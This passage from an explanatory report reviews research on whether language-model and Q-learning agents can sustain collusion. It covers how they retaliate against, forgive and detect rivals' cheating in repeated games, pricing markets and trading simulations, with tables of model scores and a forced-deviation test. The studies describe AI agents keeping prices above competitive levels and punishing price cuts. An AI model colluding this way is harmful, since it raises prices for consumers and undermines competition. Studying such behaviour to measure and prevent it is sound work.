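Proto and colleagues compared groups of similar people, so their result doesn't show how a capable player would do with a less capable partner. None of these experiments scored people on detection, retaliation or forgiveness in one game and then tested whether the scores predicted collusion in another.

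## Which components do AI game tests measure?

Most AI game tests use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in words, lists the moves so far and asks the model for its next move. Several studies use these moves to score retaliation and forgiveness, but they define the terms differently. Under some definitions, a model that goes back to cooperating gets the same forgiveness score as one that never does.

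### Scores based on the next move

The simplest method uses only the player's move in the round after an opponent's defection. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, count cooperation in that round as forgiveness and defection as retaliation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, defines the forgiveness and retaliation rates the same way.

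A player must either retaliate against a defection or forgive it, so its retaliation and forgiveness scores always sum to one. For example, a model that forgives 30% of defections retaliates against 70%. Singh and colleagues, who ran language models against 240 published strategies, describe the models as both provocable and generous. By these definitions, a model can become more generous only by becoming less provocable.

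Forgiveness here means declining to punish. A return to cooperation after a punishment usually comes at least a round later, so the score misses it. Suppose an opponent defects once in six rounds, playing C D C C C C, where C is cooperate and D is defect:

| Strategy | Its moves | Cooperates after a defection | Cooperates after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C C | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
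| Grim trigger | C C D D D D | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 |

Tit-for-tat resumes cooperation in round 4 and grim trigger never does, yet both score zero for forgiveness and 100% for retaliation. They differ only in the last column, which Affonso calls reciprocation.

A player that always defects scores 100% for retaliation, even though it isn't responding to anything. In Affonso's data, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano defected after 99.0% of its opponents' defections, but also after 97.9% of their cooperative moves. On retaliation alone, it would rank above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which defected after 95.5% of defections and only 7.2% of cooperative moves.

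Affonso's reciprocity index avoids this problem by subtracting the rate of cooperation after defection from the rate after cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 88.3 percentage points and GPT-5 Nano scores 1.1. The index has the same form as h − f, the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the earlier condition for deterring cheats. It leaves out the other half of that condition, the loss caused by the punishment, because the next move alone doesn't show how long a punishment will last.

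Singh and colleagues also use a good-partner rating, the share of games in which a player cooperates at least as often as its opponent. In the example, tit-for-tat passes because it and its opponent each cooperate five times, while grim trigger fails because it cooperates only twice. A player that always cooperates also passes, so the rating does not measure retaliation.

### Counting refusals to make peace

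Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, give retaliation and forgiveness separate formulas:

retaliatory = reactions / provocations

forgiving = forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties)

A provocation is an unprovoked defection by the opponent, and a reaction is a defection by the player immediately afterwards. A penalty occurs when the opponent defects and then cooperates to seek forgiveness, but the player keeps defecting.

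In the example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score 1/1 for retaliation. Tit-for-tat also scores 1/1 for forgiveness, because it cooperates as soon as the opponent does. Grim trigger refuses three cooperative moves, so its forgiveness score is 0/(1 + 3) = 0. Tit-for-two-tats scores 1 for forgiveness and 0 for retaliation. Together, the two scores distinguish all three strategies, which the next-move scores could not do.

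This calculation assumes that a player can forgive a defection after punishing it. The definition doesn't specify this, but Fontana and colleagues give tit-for-tat as an example of a forgiving strategy, and tit-for-tat would always score zero if punishing a defection ruled out forgiving it.

The penalties change the score only for a player that sometimes forgives, so grim trigger scores zero with or without them. If an opponent defects twice, and the player overlooks one defection but refuses three peace offers after the other, the player scores 1/(2 + 3), or 0.2, compared with 0.5 without penalties.

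Grim trigger's long punishment also raises its score for troublemaking, the tendency to defect unprovoked. Its last three defections each follow a cooperative move by the other player, so they count as unprovoked even though grim trigger is still responding to the defection in round 2.

Fontana and colleagues applied these measures to three early models, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against each of several opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

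Random opponents are a poor choice for testing reciprocity, because they don't cooperate to make amends and punishing them doesn't change what they do next. The models were prompted to get as many points as possible in the long run, and defecting in every round is the best way to do that against an opponent whose moves don't depend on theirs. Llama 3 may therefore have played better than the other two models. A high forgiving score could mean that a model was trying to restore cooperation, or that it failed to detect that its opponent wasn't responding.

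### Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which he classes as cooperation games. Nearly all of these had a known length of ten rounds. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper versions, played each other and a set of fixed strategies. The nine more advanced models played only the fixed strategies, once per game.

He calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates after more than 60% of cooperative moves and fewer than 10% of defections, and compares this pattern to tit-for-tat. A grudge-holder meets the same condition but cooperates after fewer than 3% of defections, which he compares to grim trigger. Some of his results, pooled over the ten cooperation games, were:

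| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after a defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
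| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

The labels misdescribe both strategies in the six-round example. Tit-for-tat cooperates after every cooperative move and never after a defection, so it counts as a grudge-holder. Grim trigger cooperates after 25% of cooperative moves, so it counts as a "weak reciprocator", the label for rates between 20% and 40%.

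A wider range of opponents doesn't solve the problem. Affonso's models faced 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. Exact tit-for-tat would score 100% and 0% against any of them. Grim trigger would score about 80% and 0% overall, if strategies with no stated first move begin by cooperating. Both would therefore count as grudge-holders. Grim trigger's first score is that high because eight of the 13 strategies never defect against a player who cooperates, and so never trigger its punishment.

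Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in how they treat an opponent that has defected and then gone back to cooperating. The pooled rate of cooperation after cooperation combines rounds played against such opponents with many in which neither player has defected. The rate also depends on how a model plays the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, presumably because its opponent could no longer respond. If its opponents cooperated as often in round 9 as they did on average, leaving out the last round would raise its rate from 77.5% to about 87%. Affonso has published every move, so someone could calculate directly how often each model cooperates with an opponent that has stopped defecting.

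The 3% cut-off also separates models that behaved almost identically. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 5 of 181 defections (2.8%), which makes it a grudge-holder. Claude Opus 4.5 did so after 7 of 172 (4.1%) and is a strict reciprocator. Affonso also classes GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although it cooperated after 3 of 195 defections (1.5%), which is below his cut-off.

Affonso argues that forgiving a few per cent of defections keeps strict reciprocators from getting stuck in mutual defection. But at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5%, two copies that were both defecting would take 11 rounds on average before either cooperated, which is longer than the ten-round game.

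Pooling the ten games adds another complication. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but the others include four-player contribution games and a game in which players choose whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. In the bar game, an unwelcome move isn't cheating on a partner, and staying away next time isn't clearly retaliation.

The large differences between models are still informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both respond strongly to their opponents' moves, while GPT-5 Nano hardly responds at all. But these differences are specific to model versions. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A firm that tested one version and then upgraded could end up with an agent that behaves very differently.

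### Asking for the whole strategy

If nobody defects during a game, there is no retaliation or forgiveness to score. This happened in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) when models played each other. In games that would last at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When the models knew there would be exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and it did so in the last round.

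Their main method avoids the problem by describing a previous round and asking the model for its next move. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The five answers make up a memory-one strategy, which gives the probability of cooperating in each of these situations. The payoffs were the same as in Axelrod's tournament. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated out of 50 trials:

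| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both defected every time after a round in which only the opponent had defected, so their retaliation scores would be identical. They differ completely in the last two columns, which show whether they return to cooperation. Against the opponent in the six-round example, Claude Sonnet 4 would make the same moves as tit-for-tat, and GPT-4o would make the same moves as grim trigger.

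Claude Sonnet 4 plays a strategy that game theorists call Forgiver, not tit-for-tat. Forgiver punishes by defecting (D) for one round and then cooperates (C) again, even if the opponent is still defecting. Against an opponent that plays C D D D D D, tit-for-tat plays C C D D D D, while Forgiver plays C C D C D C.

Forgiver retaliates against every defection from mutual cooperation, but this doesn't deter a persistent cheater. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. This averages 3, the same as cooperating. Because each gain of 2 comes one round before the loss of 2, cheating is slightly better if future points count for less than present ones. Pal and colleagues found that Forgiver is an equilibrium in an endless game with no discounting, but not if the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. GPT-4o's grim trigger is still an equilibrium under that 1%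 chance. Tit-for-tat also makes cheating on mutual cooperation no better than cooperating if δ is at least two-thirds.

A stronger temptation to defect makes the weakness much worse. In further experiments, two cooperators earned 10 each, a lone defector earned 10 + x and two defectors earned x each. Claude Sonnet 4 kept using Forgiver for every value of x below 10. At x = 8, an opponent that always defected would alternate between earning 18 and 8, averaging 13, compared with 10 for cooperating. A longer punishment would fix this, as it would for the one-period price war in the earlier pricing example, but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't lengthen its punishment.

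Despite this, Claude's strategies won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held among the five models' strategies. Most of those strategies began by cooperating and kept cooperating with any opponent that did the same, so Forgiver rarely met a persistent cheater.

Memory-one strategies can't represent a punishment that lasts exactly five rounds, because that requires counting. The prompt also leaves out everything before the last round, so the model can't tell a first offence from a tenth. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its opponent had exploited it in the round before that. A score based only on the move right after the exploitation would miss this delayed punishment.

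### The same model in two tests

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both Affonso's study and Pal and colleagues' study, and its results are hard to reconcile. In Affonso's games, it cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves, less often than after their defections. In Pal and colleagues' memory-one test, it cooperated in 99 of 100 trials after the opponent had cooperated.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Affonso pooled ten different games, showed the full history and announced the last round. He also randomised the names and order of the two options. In Pal and colleagues' main prompt, cooperation was always option L, which came first. If Llama tended to pick the first option listed, that would have looked like cooperation in their test but largely averaged out in Affonso's. Neither study was designed to settle which explanation is right.

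Small changes in wording can also change a model's strategy within a single study. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched from a lenient version of tit-for-tat to grim trigger, even when that probability was 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with Forgiver at every probability up to 50%.

Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all switched to defecting nearly every time. A firm would probably give its pricing agent a similar instruction, so a score from a neutral prompt may describe an agent that no firm would use. These scores would have to hold across prompts before they could predict behavior in markets, and even then they might not.

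### When refusing to forgive is profitable

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against an agent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. The researchers described the model as particularly unforgiving, and the result held when they changed the labels, the units and the cover story.

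When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other agent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. It may have been exploiting a harmless opponent rather than punishing it. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points a round, while defecting against a cooperator earned 10. Because the opponent cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, defecting for the rest of the game also earned the most points. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates that defection in tests of this kind can be exploitation as well as punishment.

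The six-round example also cannot distinguish a grudge from exploitation, because its opponent never retaliates. The same is true of any test that counts refusals to return to cooperation with such an opponent. To distinguish the two, the test would need an opponent that responds to continued defection. A player that only wanted to exploit its opponent would then have a reason to stop, while one using grim trigger would keep defecting.

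An opponent that cooperates too soon can also hide a player's willingness to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pricing rule from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* is called win-stay, lose-shift, and it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro played a less consistent version of it, and that GPT-5's strategy fell between it and Forgiver. What this strategy does after a defection depends on the opponent:

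| Opponent's moves | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C D C C C C | C C D C C C | C C D D D D | C C D D D D |
| C D D C C C | C C D D C C | C C D D D D | C C D C C C |

In the first row, the opponent returns to cooperation immediately, and win-stay, lose-shift looks exactly like grim trigger. In the second, the opponent defects for one more round while being punished, and win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation before tit-for-tat does. Prices recovered this way in the pricing example.

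The next-move score wrongly counts this return to cooperation as a decision not to punish, because it directly follows a defection. In the second row, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after one of the opponent's two defections, so it scores 50% for forgiveness even though it did punish the opponent.

### Exact histories leave detection untested

In all five studies, the model receives an exact record of its opponent's moves. For example, Akata and colleagues' prompt lists both players' choices and winnings for each past round. The model has to read the record correctly, but it doesn't have to infer those moves. A firm in a market with secret discounts would have no such record.

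Fontana and colleagues checked whether models could read the history of a game. They asked questions such as what a player did in round 5 or how many points it had so far, and accuracy on most types of question was between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and points until the researchers added running totals to the prompt. This check is useful because a model that misreads the history might retaliate against the wrong move, but it tests reading comprehension rather than detection. Singh and colleagues came closer to testing detection when they changed an opponent's strategy in the middle of a game, although the model could still see every move.

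When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the single defection, much as people did in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. But the defection was still visible to GPT-4, and only the reason for it was uncertain.

A score based on exact histories could therefore overstate how well an agent would deter cheating in a noisy market. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the signal from the earlier example, which catches 60% of cheats and falsely reports cheating in 10% of honest periods. If it responded to bad signals as it does to defection, and to good signals as it does to cooperation, its reciprocity index measured against the opponent's actual moves would fall from 88 points to 44.

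A higher index wouldn't always be better. The firms in that example earned more when they reacted only to very bad signals, even though this narrowed the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

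## How well do AI agents detect cheating they cannot see directly?

In the usual game test, a model can look up its rivals' moves, but a firm whose rivals can give secret discounts has to judge from indirect evidence, such as its own sales, whether anyone cheated.

### What a detection test has to measure

A detection test gives the agent a signal that depends partly on what its rival did and partly on chance. Because the tester scripts the rival, the tester knows in which periods the rival cheated. Comparing these with the periods in which the agent suspected cheating gives the agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

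To tell whether an agent misses cheating because it is a poor detector or because the signal is poor, a tester needs to know the best detection rate the signal allows. In the earlier example, cheating lowered a normally distributed signal by 1.53 standard deviations. No rule with a 10% false-alarm rate can catch more than 60% of cheats from one such signal. An agent that catches 40% at the same false-alarm rate therefore misses a third of the cheats it could have caught.

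A retaliation rate is no substitute, because it mixes detection with willingness to punish. Take three agents that each retaliate after 60% of cheats:

| Agent | How it decides | Retaliates after a cheat | Retaliates after honest play | Retaliates when told of a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Catches 60% of cheats, suspects 10% of honest periods, always punishes | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Y | Catches 90% of cheats, suspects 15% of honest periods, punishes two times in three | 60% | 10% | 67% |
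| Z | Ignores the signal, punishes 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Measuring retaliation after honest play exposes Z, but X and Y still look identical. They differ only when the tester tells them outright that the rival cheated. Dividing Y's 60% by its 67% gives back its hit rate of 90%. (This assumes that Y is as willing to punish on suspicion as on certainty. If it isn't, the tester could ask it before each move how likely it thinks cheating is.)

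For now, X and Y deter a rival equally well, because they retaliate equally often and only that frequency affects the rival's decision. But if their firms bought better data, X could punish every instance of cheating, while Y would never punish more than two in three.

The test also needs many honest periods. The most profitable trigger rules in the earlier example had false-alarm rates of 1% or less. An agent with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 honest periods without a false alarm, so a short test could easily fail to distinguish it from an agent that never raises one.

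### Visible moves, hidden strategies

Singh and colleagues tested whether models notice when an opponent changes strategy halfway through a prisoner's dilemma. According to their results table, the best-performing model took 3.7 rounds to recover and ten human participants took 5.4.

These numbers are hard to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, the models match or beat people, but according to its introduction, people adapt faster. The table also lists a recovery time of 2.1 rounds for the model against an opponent that never switched, when there was nothing to recover from. After an opponent switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly climbed back. Singh and colleagues treat the climb as adaptation, but cooperating more with an opponent that now defects would usually be a mistake.

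The moves were visible, so an agent could respond quickly without inferring that its opponent's strategy had changed. Tit-for-tat, for example, would have responded to the switch one round later just by copying the opponent's last move.

In one game in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The model could see the opponent's past actions but not the probabilities. The researchers asked the model to estimate the probabilities, and also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate them from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's answers.

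In a version of the task closer to detecting a cheat, the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. When each type played with a single set of probabilities, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type played differently in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. Sobotka and colleagues report overall accuracy, not separate rates for the two kinds of error.

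The models also became worse at revising their estimates as the game went on. Early in a game, the estimates read from their internal activity changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the actual and correct changes was less than half its initial value. An agent with this weakness might be slow to suspect a rival that starts cheating after a long honest spell. The probes also recovered the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cheating only in the middle of the game, but they didn't test this.

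The models did not make full use of what they had worked out. In about 95% of games, the best response to the estimate in the model's internal activity would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play, although its internal estimate was good enough for nearly all of the remaining improvement. One reason was a preference for the option labelled A. The models often chose A with a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but were much less reliable when B was better.

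So an agent that doesn't retaliate may have missed the cheating, chosen to overlook it, or had the evidence and failed to use it. In the last case, it would look like agent Y in the table even if it was willing to punish.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, since counting the moves listed in the prompt gives roughly the opponent's probabilities. It may also not apply to stronger models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimates and actions largely closed in games with two actions, but it reopened in games with three, and pricing agents have many more than three.

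### Slow replies and second-hand reports

An agent can also gain from cheating because the response comes late. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds, choosing a move every second. Each change of move took effect after a fixed delay, and the other agent saw it when it took effect. The delay weakened retaliation without making detection harder, because a victim knew about a defection as soon as it started losing points, but its own reply took effect late.

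Slower retaliation should in theory make cheating more tempting, and mutual cooperation did fall at delays of 5 and 10 seconds with both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. It partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues think it recovered because the agents mostly played something like tit-for-tat, and long delays left them less time to trade retaliations. A simple program that usually plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise defects more often as the delay grows, produced the same pattern. The evidence is thin, because there were ten games at each delay and the prompts gave every agent a highly agreeable personality.

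One agent's notes suggest that a cheater can also misread its opponent. The agent wrote that its opponent "didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then defected again. The prompt had explained the delay, but the agent apparently mistook a slow reply for tolerance. Punishment can't deter an agent that doesn't connect it with its own cheating, so both sides of a cartel need some ability to interpret each other's actions.

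Agents can also learn about cheating from each other. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which one agent can give up some of its payoff to provide a larger benefit to another. No two agents meet twice, so a victim can't retaliate. Instead, it posts a public message about how the other agent behaved, and that agent's later partners can read it before deciding whether to help. This gossip increased cooperation, and the others identified and gradually shut out agents that persistently refused to help.

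The agent that posts the message always knows what its partner did, so the readers have to decide whether the message is honest, not whether an ambiguous event was cheating. The lysine producers faced a similar problem with each other's sales reports. A persistent defector is also the easiest to catch, since every partner has the same behavior to report. A firm that undercuts one month in six would leave a more mixed record.

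### Hiding a rival's prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct market evidence. In its experiments, agents running on a 32-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek set prices in the pricing game from the first section. When both agents could see each other's past prices, the average price over ten runs settled at 1.80, or 22% above the Nash price. When one agent could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average was 1.58, or 7% above the Nash price.

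Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall from a model with grim trigger and no false alarms. If a firm's rival detects cheating with probability ρ, the firm has no reason to cheat when

δ ≥ gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + ρ × (colluding profit − Nash profit))

This is the earlier condition with h = ρ and f = 0. For the profits of 10, 15 and 6 used before, it becomes δ ≥ 5/(5 + 4ρ). Firms need a δ of at least 0.56 if they detect all cheating and 0.68 if they detect 60% of it. If δ is 0.9, they need to detect only 14%.

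By this condition, a 3.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating in the experiment. The agents' prompts set δ at 0.95. At the monopoly price, the most profitable price cut gains 0.075, and a return to competition costs 0.114 in every later period. The condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it can explain such a large fall only if the agent with less data detected almost no cheating.

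That agent could have detected a price cut from its own sales. Demand in this game has no random element, so if an agent keeps its price the same and its sales fall, its rival must have cut its price. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the rival tried 1.65 early on and later charged 1.55, but the agent with less data stayed at about 1.60 even after being undercut. A drop in the rival's price from 1.65 to 1.55 would reduce that agent's sales by about 17%.

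The same model played both roles, so the experiment varied the data and not the agent's skill. But the harm from missing data depends on skill, because an agent that could work out its rival's price from its own sales would have lost little.

However, the two agents may have failed to reach a high price together, rather than reached one and been unable to police it. The agent with less data chose 1.60 in the second round and stayed there, so it never had a high price to protect. It also couldn't see its rival's attempt to lead prices up.

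Hiding the prices mattered less with GPT-5-mini. Over five runs of each version, the average price fell from 57% above the Nash price to 42% above it. Both averages are higher than the monopoly price, so if both agents had charged the average price, hiding the prices would have raised each agent's profit from 0.24 to 0.32 per period. A fall in prices is therefore not a reliable sign that the agents have become worse at colluding.

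### Traders who see only the total

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) came closer to a controlled test of detection, using a simulated financial market. In each period, two traders privately learn an asset's value, which can be positive or negative, and place orders. Random orders from other people also arrive, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. Large orders move the price against the traders, so the two earn more if both keep their orders small. A trader cheats by placing a larger order than agreed.

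Tran and Yu told traders run by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to each order 0.35 times the asset's value, and to punish cheating by ordering 1.0 times the value. They then made one trader cheat for a period and compared its rival's next order with the order in an identical market where nobody cheated.

When the traders could see each other's orders, the rival's order increased by 0.34 times the asset's value. When they could see only the total, it increased by 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. The traders in this version also punished when nobody had cheated, which Tran and Yu called "false alarms". Their combined orders averaged 0.97 times the asset's value, instead of the agreed 0.70.

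This design is useful because the instruction to punish controls for the traders' willingness to do so, leaving the signal as the main difference. But the instruction also told the traders how to judge the signal. For a positive value, it told them to punish if the total exceeded the agreed amount by more than 1, which is one standard deviation of the random orders. A trader that always followed this rule would raise a false alarm in about 16% of honest periods and catch only about a third of cheats.

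Punishing also increases the total, so one false alarm often triggers another. If two traders followed the rule exactly, their combined orders would be roughly 1.0 times the asset's value, about the same as Qwen3-8B's 0.97. The false alarms therefore reflect the rule and the market rather than the model's ability to detect cheating.

A better rule wouldn't have helped much. If both traders place the orders that maximise their joint profit, and the asset's value is one standard deviation from zero, the most profitable cheat changes the total by 0.27 standard deviations of the noise. With a 10% false-alarm rate, even an ideal detector would catch only about 16% of such cheats from a single period.

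In 24 tests, Tran and Yu found no significant response to cheating among traders that had no instruction to punish it, even though the traders could see each other's orders. Better detection wouldn't have changed this, because they already knew exactly what their rival had done.

### Learning programs at different noise levels

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), a later paper by Calvano and colleagues, tests the effect of noise on Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and learn only from their own profits. Tran and Yu list it among the studies in which Q-learners that set prices learn to reward and punish each other, and note that other researchers attribute such behaviour to quirks of the learning process.

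In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learners collude through trigger strategies when there is little noise. When there is more noise, they still trade less than competitive traders would, but because of a learning bias. When a large order loses money by bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops placing it, so it never finds out that the estimate was too low.

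Tran and Yu ran their own version of both cases:

| | More noise | Less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's response to a forced cheat | None | Trades more aggressively |
| Cheater's gain, as a share of one period's Nash profit | About 23% | About 1% |

With more noise, the programs' trading moved most of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, although neither program punished the other. Programs that valued only the current period traded even less, which the threat of punishment can't explain. A Q-learner with no rival also traded too little. When Tran and Yu let the programs calculate what every possible order would have earned, the apparent collusion disappeared.

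With less noise, the rival responded in all five sets of runs, and the response was significant in three. However, the response was too weak to make cheating unprofitable.

This fits the theory that noise weakens punishment, although the two cases also differed in what the programs remembered from the previous period. It doesn't show that noise made the programs worse at *detecting* cheating. If a signal carries little information about what the rival did, responding to it earns little, so a program that learns from profits has no incentive to respond.

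### Scarce, or just untested?

Good data is scarce in some markets. When random orders hide the effect of cheating, even the most capable trader will miss most cheating or raise constant false alarms. This limit applies to every agent, so it can't explain why one agent colludes better than another in the same market.

The evidence that agents lack the *skill* to detect hidden cheating is much weaker. The best example is the pricing agent that didn't react to its sales, but it may have had no high price to defend. The models in Sobotka and colleagues' study had more trouble using their estimates than forming them, at least when the estimate required only one step of reasoning. The uninstructed traders failed to punish cheating they could see directly, so they lacked retaliation.

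None of the two-player games and market experiments above measured how often a language model correctly suspects hidden cheating or how often it suspects an honest rival, so whether detection is scarce remains untested. For an agent that can write and run code, interpreting a noisy sales figure is a routine statistical problem, so the data would probably limit its detection more than its own ability would.

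If detection skill does matter, false alarms may be a bigger problem than missed cheats. A patient firm can deter its rival while missing most cheats if it rarely punishes an honest rival. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the share of cheats the firms must catch under grim trigger from 14% to about 36%. Even then, their collusion ends at the first false alarm. An agent that infers cheating from every bad week would get a high retaliation score but be a very poor cartel member.

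## Do AI pricing agents punish price cuts and then return to high prices?

Stable high prices don't show how an agent would respond to a price cut, so researchers have to force its rival to make one. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with Q-learners in the pricing game from the first section, making one program cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Nobody had programmed them to retaliate or to return to cooperation.

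Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of programs, each trained for 2.5 million periods. For every 10 cents that one program cut its price, the other cut its own by about 13 cents in the next period, and the program that cut first lost money. But when one program raised its price, the other also lowered its own, by about 13 cents for every 10-cent increase. A firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so there is no cheating to punish. The programs seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices. This reaction still makes price cuts unprofitable, so it counts as enforcement, but "punishment" may be a misleading name for it.

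A one-period price cut is also an easy test for pricing programs to pass. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the cheater follow a plan of any length against similar programs, cheating was profitable on average.

### Inferring punishment from prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2026). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their method and repeats part of it with a cheaper model. In each of the original runs, two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. They saw the last 100 periods of market data and their own plans, which they rewrote every period. One version of the instructions told them to avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above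 the Nash price under both versions, and were higher under the first.

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by estimating how much an agent's price depended on its own previous price and its rival's. For each dollar that its rival's previous price was lower, an agent charged about 10 cents less with the first version of the instructions and about 2 cents less with the second. They read this as consistent with agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

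A firm that cares only about this week's profit, and has no interest in punishing anyone, would also cut its price when its rival does. If firm B charges 1.925, firm A's most profitable price is about 1.66, but if B charges 1.473, A's most profitable price is also 1.473. A's price therefore falls by 0.19 when B's falls by 0.45, or about 41 cents for every dollar. This means a positive correlation can't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, and the correlation for GPT-4 was much weaker than ordinary competition alone could produce.

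Two later results confirm the problem. Tran and Yu ran the same analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it that future profits don't count. It lowered its price by 21 cents for each dollar its rival cut, twice the figure for GPT-4, even though an agent that ignores future profits has no reason to punish. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a stronger response under the second version of the instructions (17 cents per dollar) than under the first (8 cents). But the average price under the second version was below the Nash price, so those agents mostly had no high price to protect.

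The method also fails in the opposite case, when two agents hold exactly the same high price in every period. There is then no variation to analyse, however strongly the agents would respond to a cut.

Fish and colleagues also reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with text expressing concern about starting a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. It chose significantly higher prices. This is good evidence that GPT-4's written plans affected its prices. It shows that an agent that fears a price war keeps its price up, but it doesn't show that any agent would fight one. Two agents could both charge high prices because they feared retaliation that neither would carry out.

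Agents' written responses can also be a poor guide to their behavior. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated when a rival cut its price.

### How the forced-deviation test works

Tran and Yu's test makes a price cut happen and measures what it changes. For a pair of trained pricing agents, the steps are:

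1. Let the agents play until the end of a normal session, then save the whole market, including each agent's history and the random numbers that will shape its next answers.
2. Make two copies. In one of them, replace firm A's price for one period with a price 10% lower, for example 1.63 instead of 1.81.
3. Let both copies run for eight more periods, with A free to choose its own price again.
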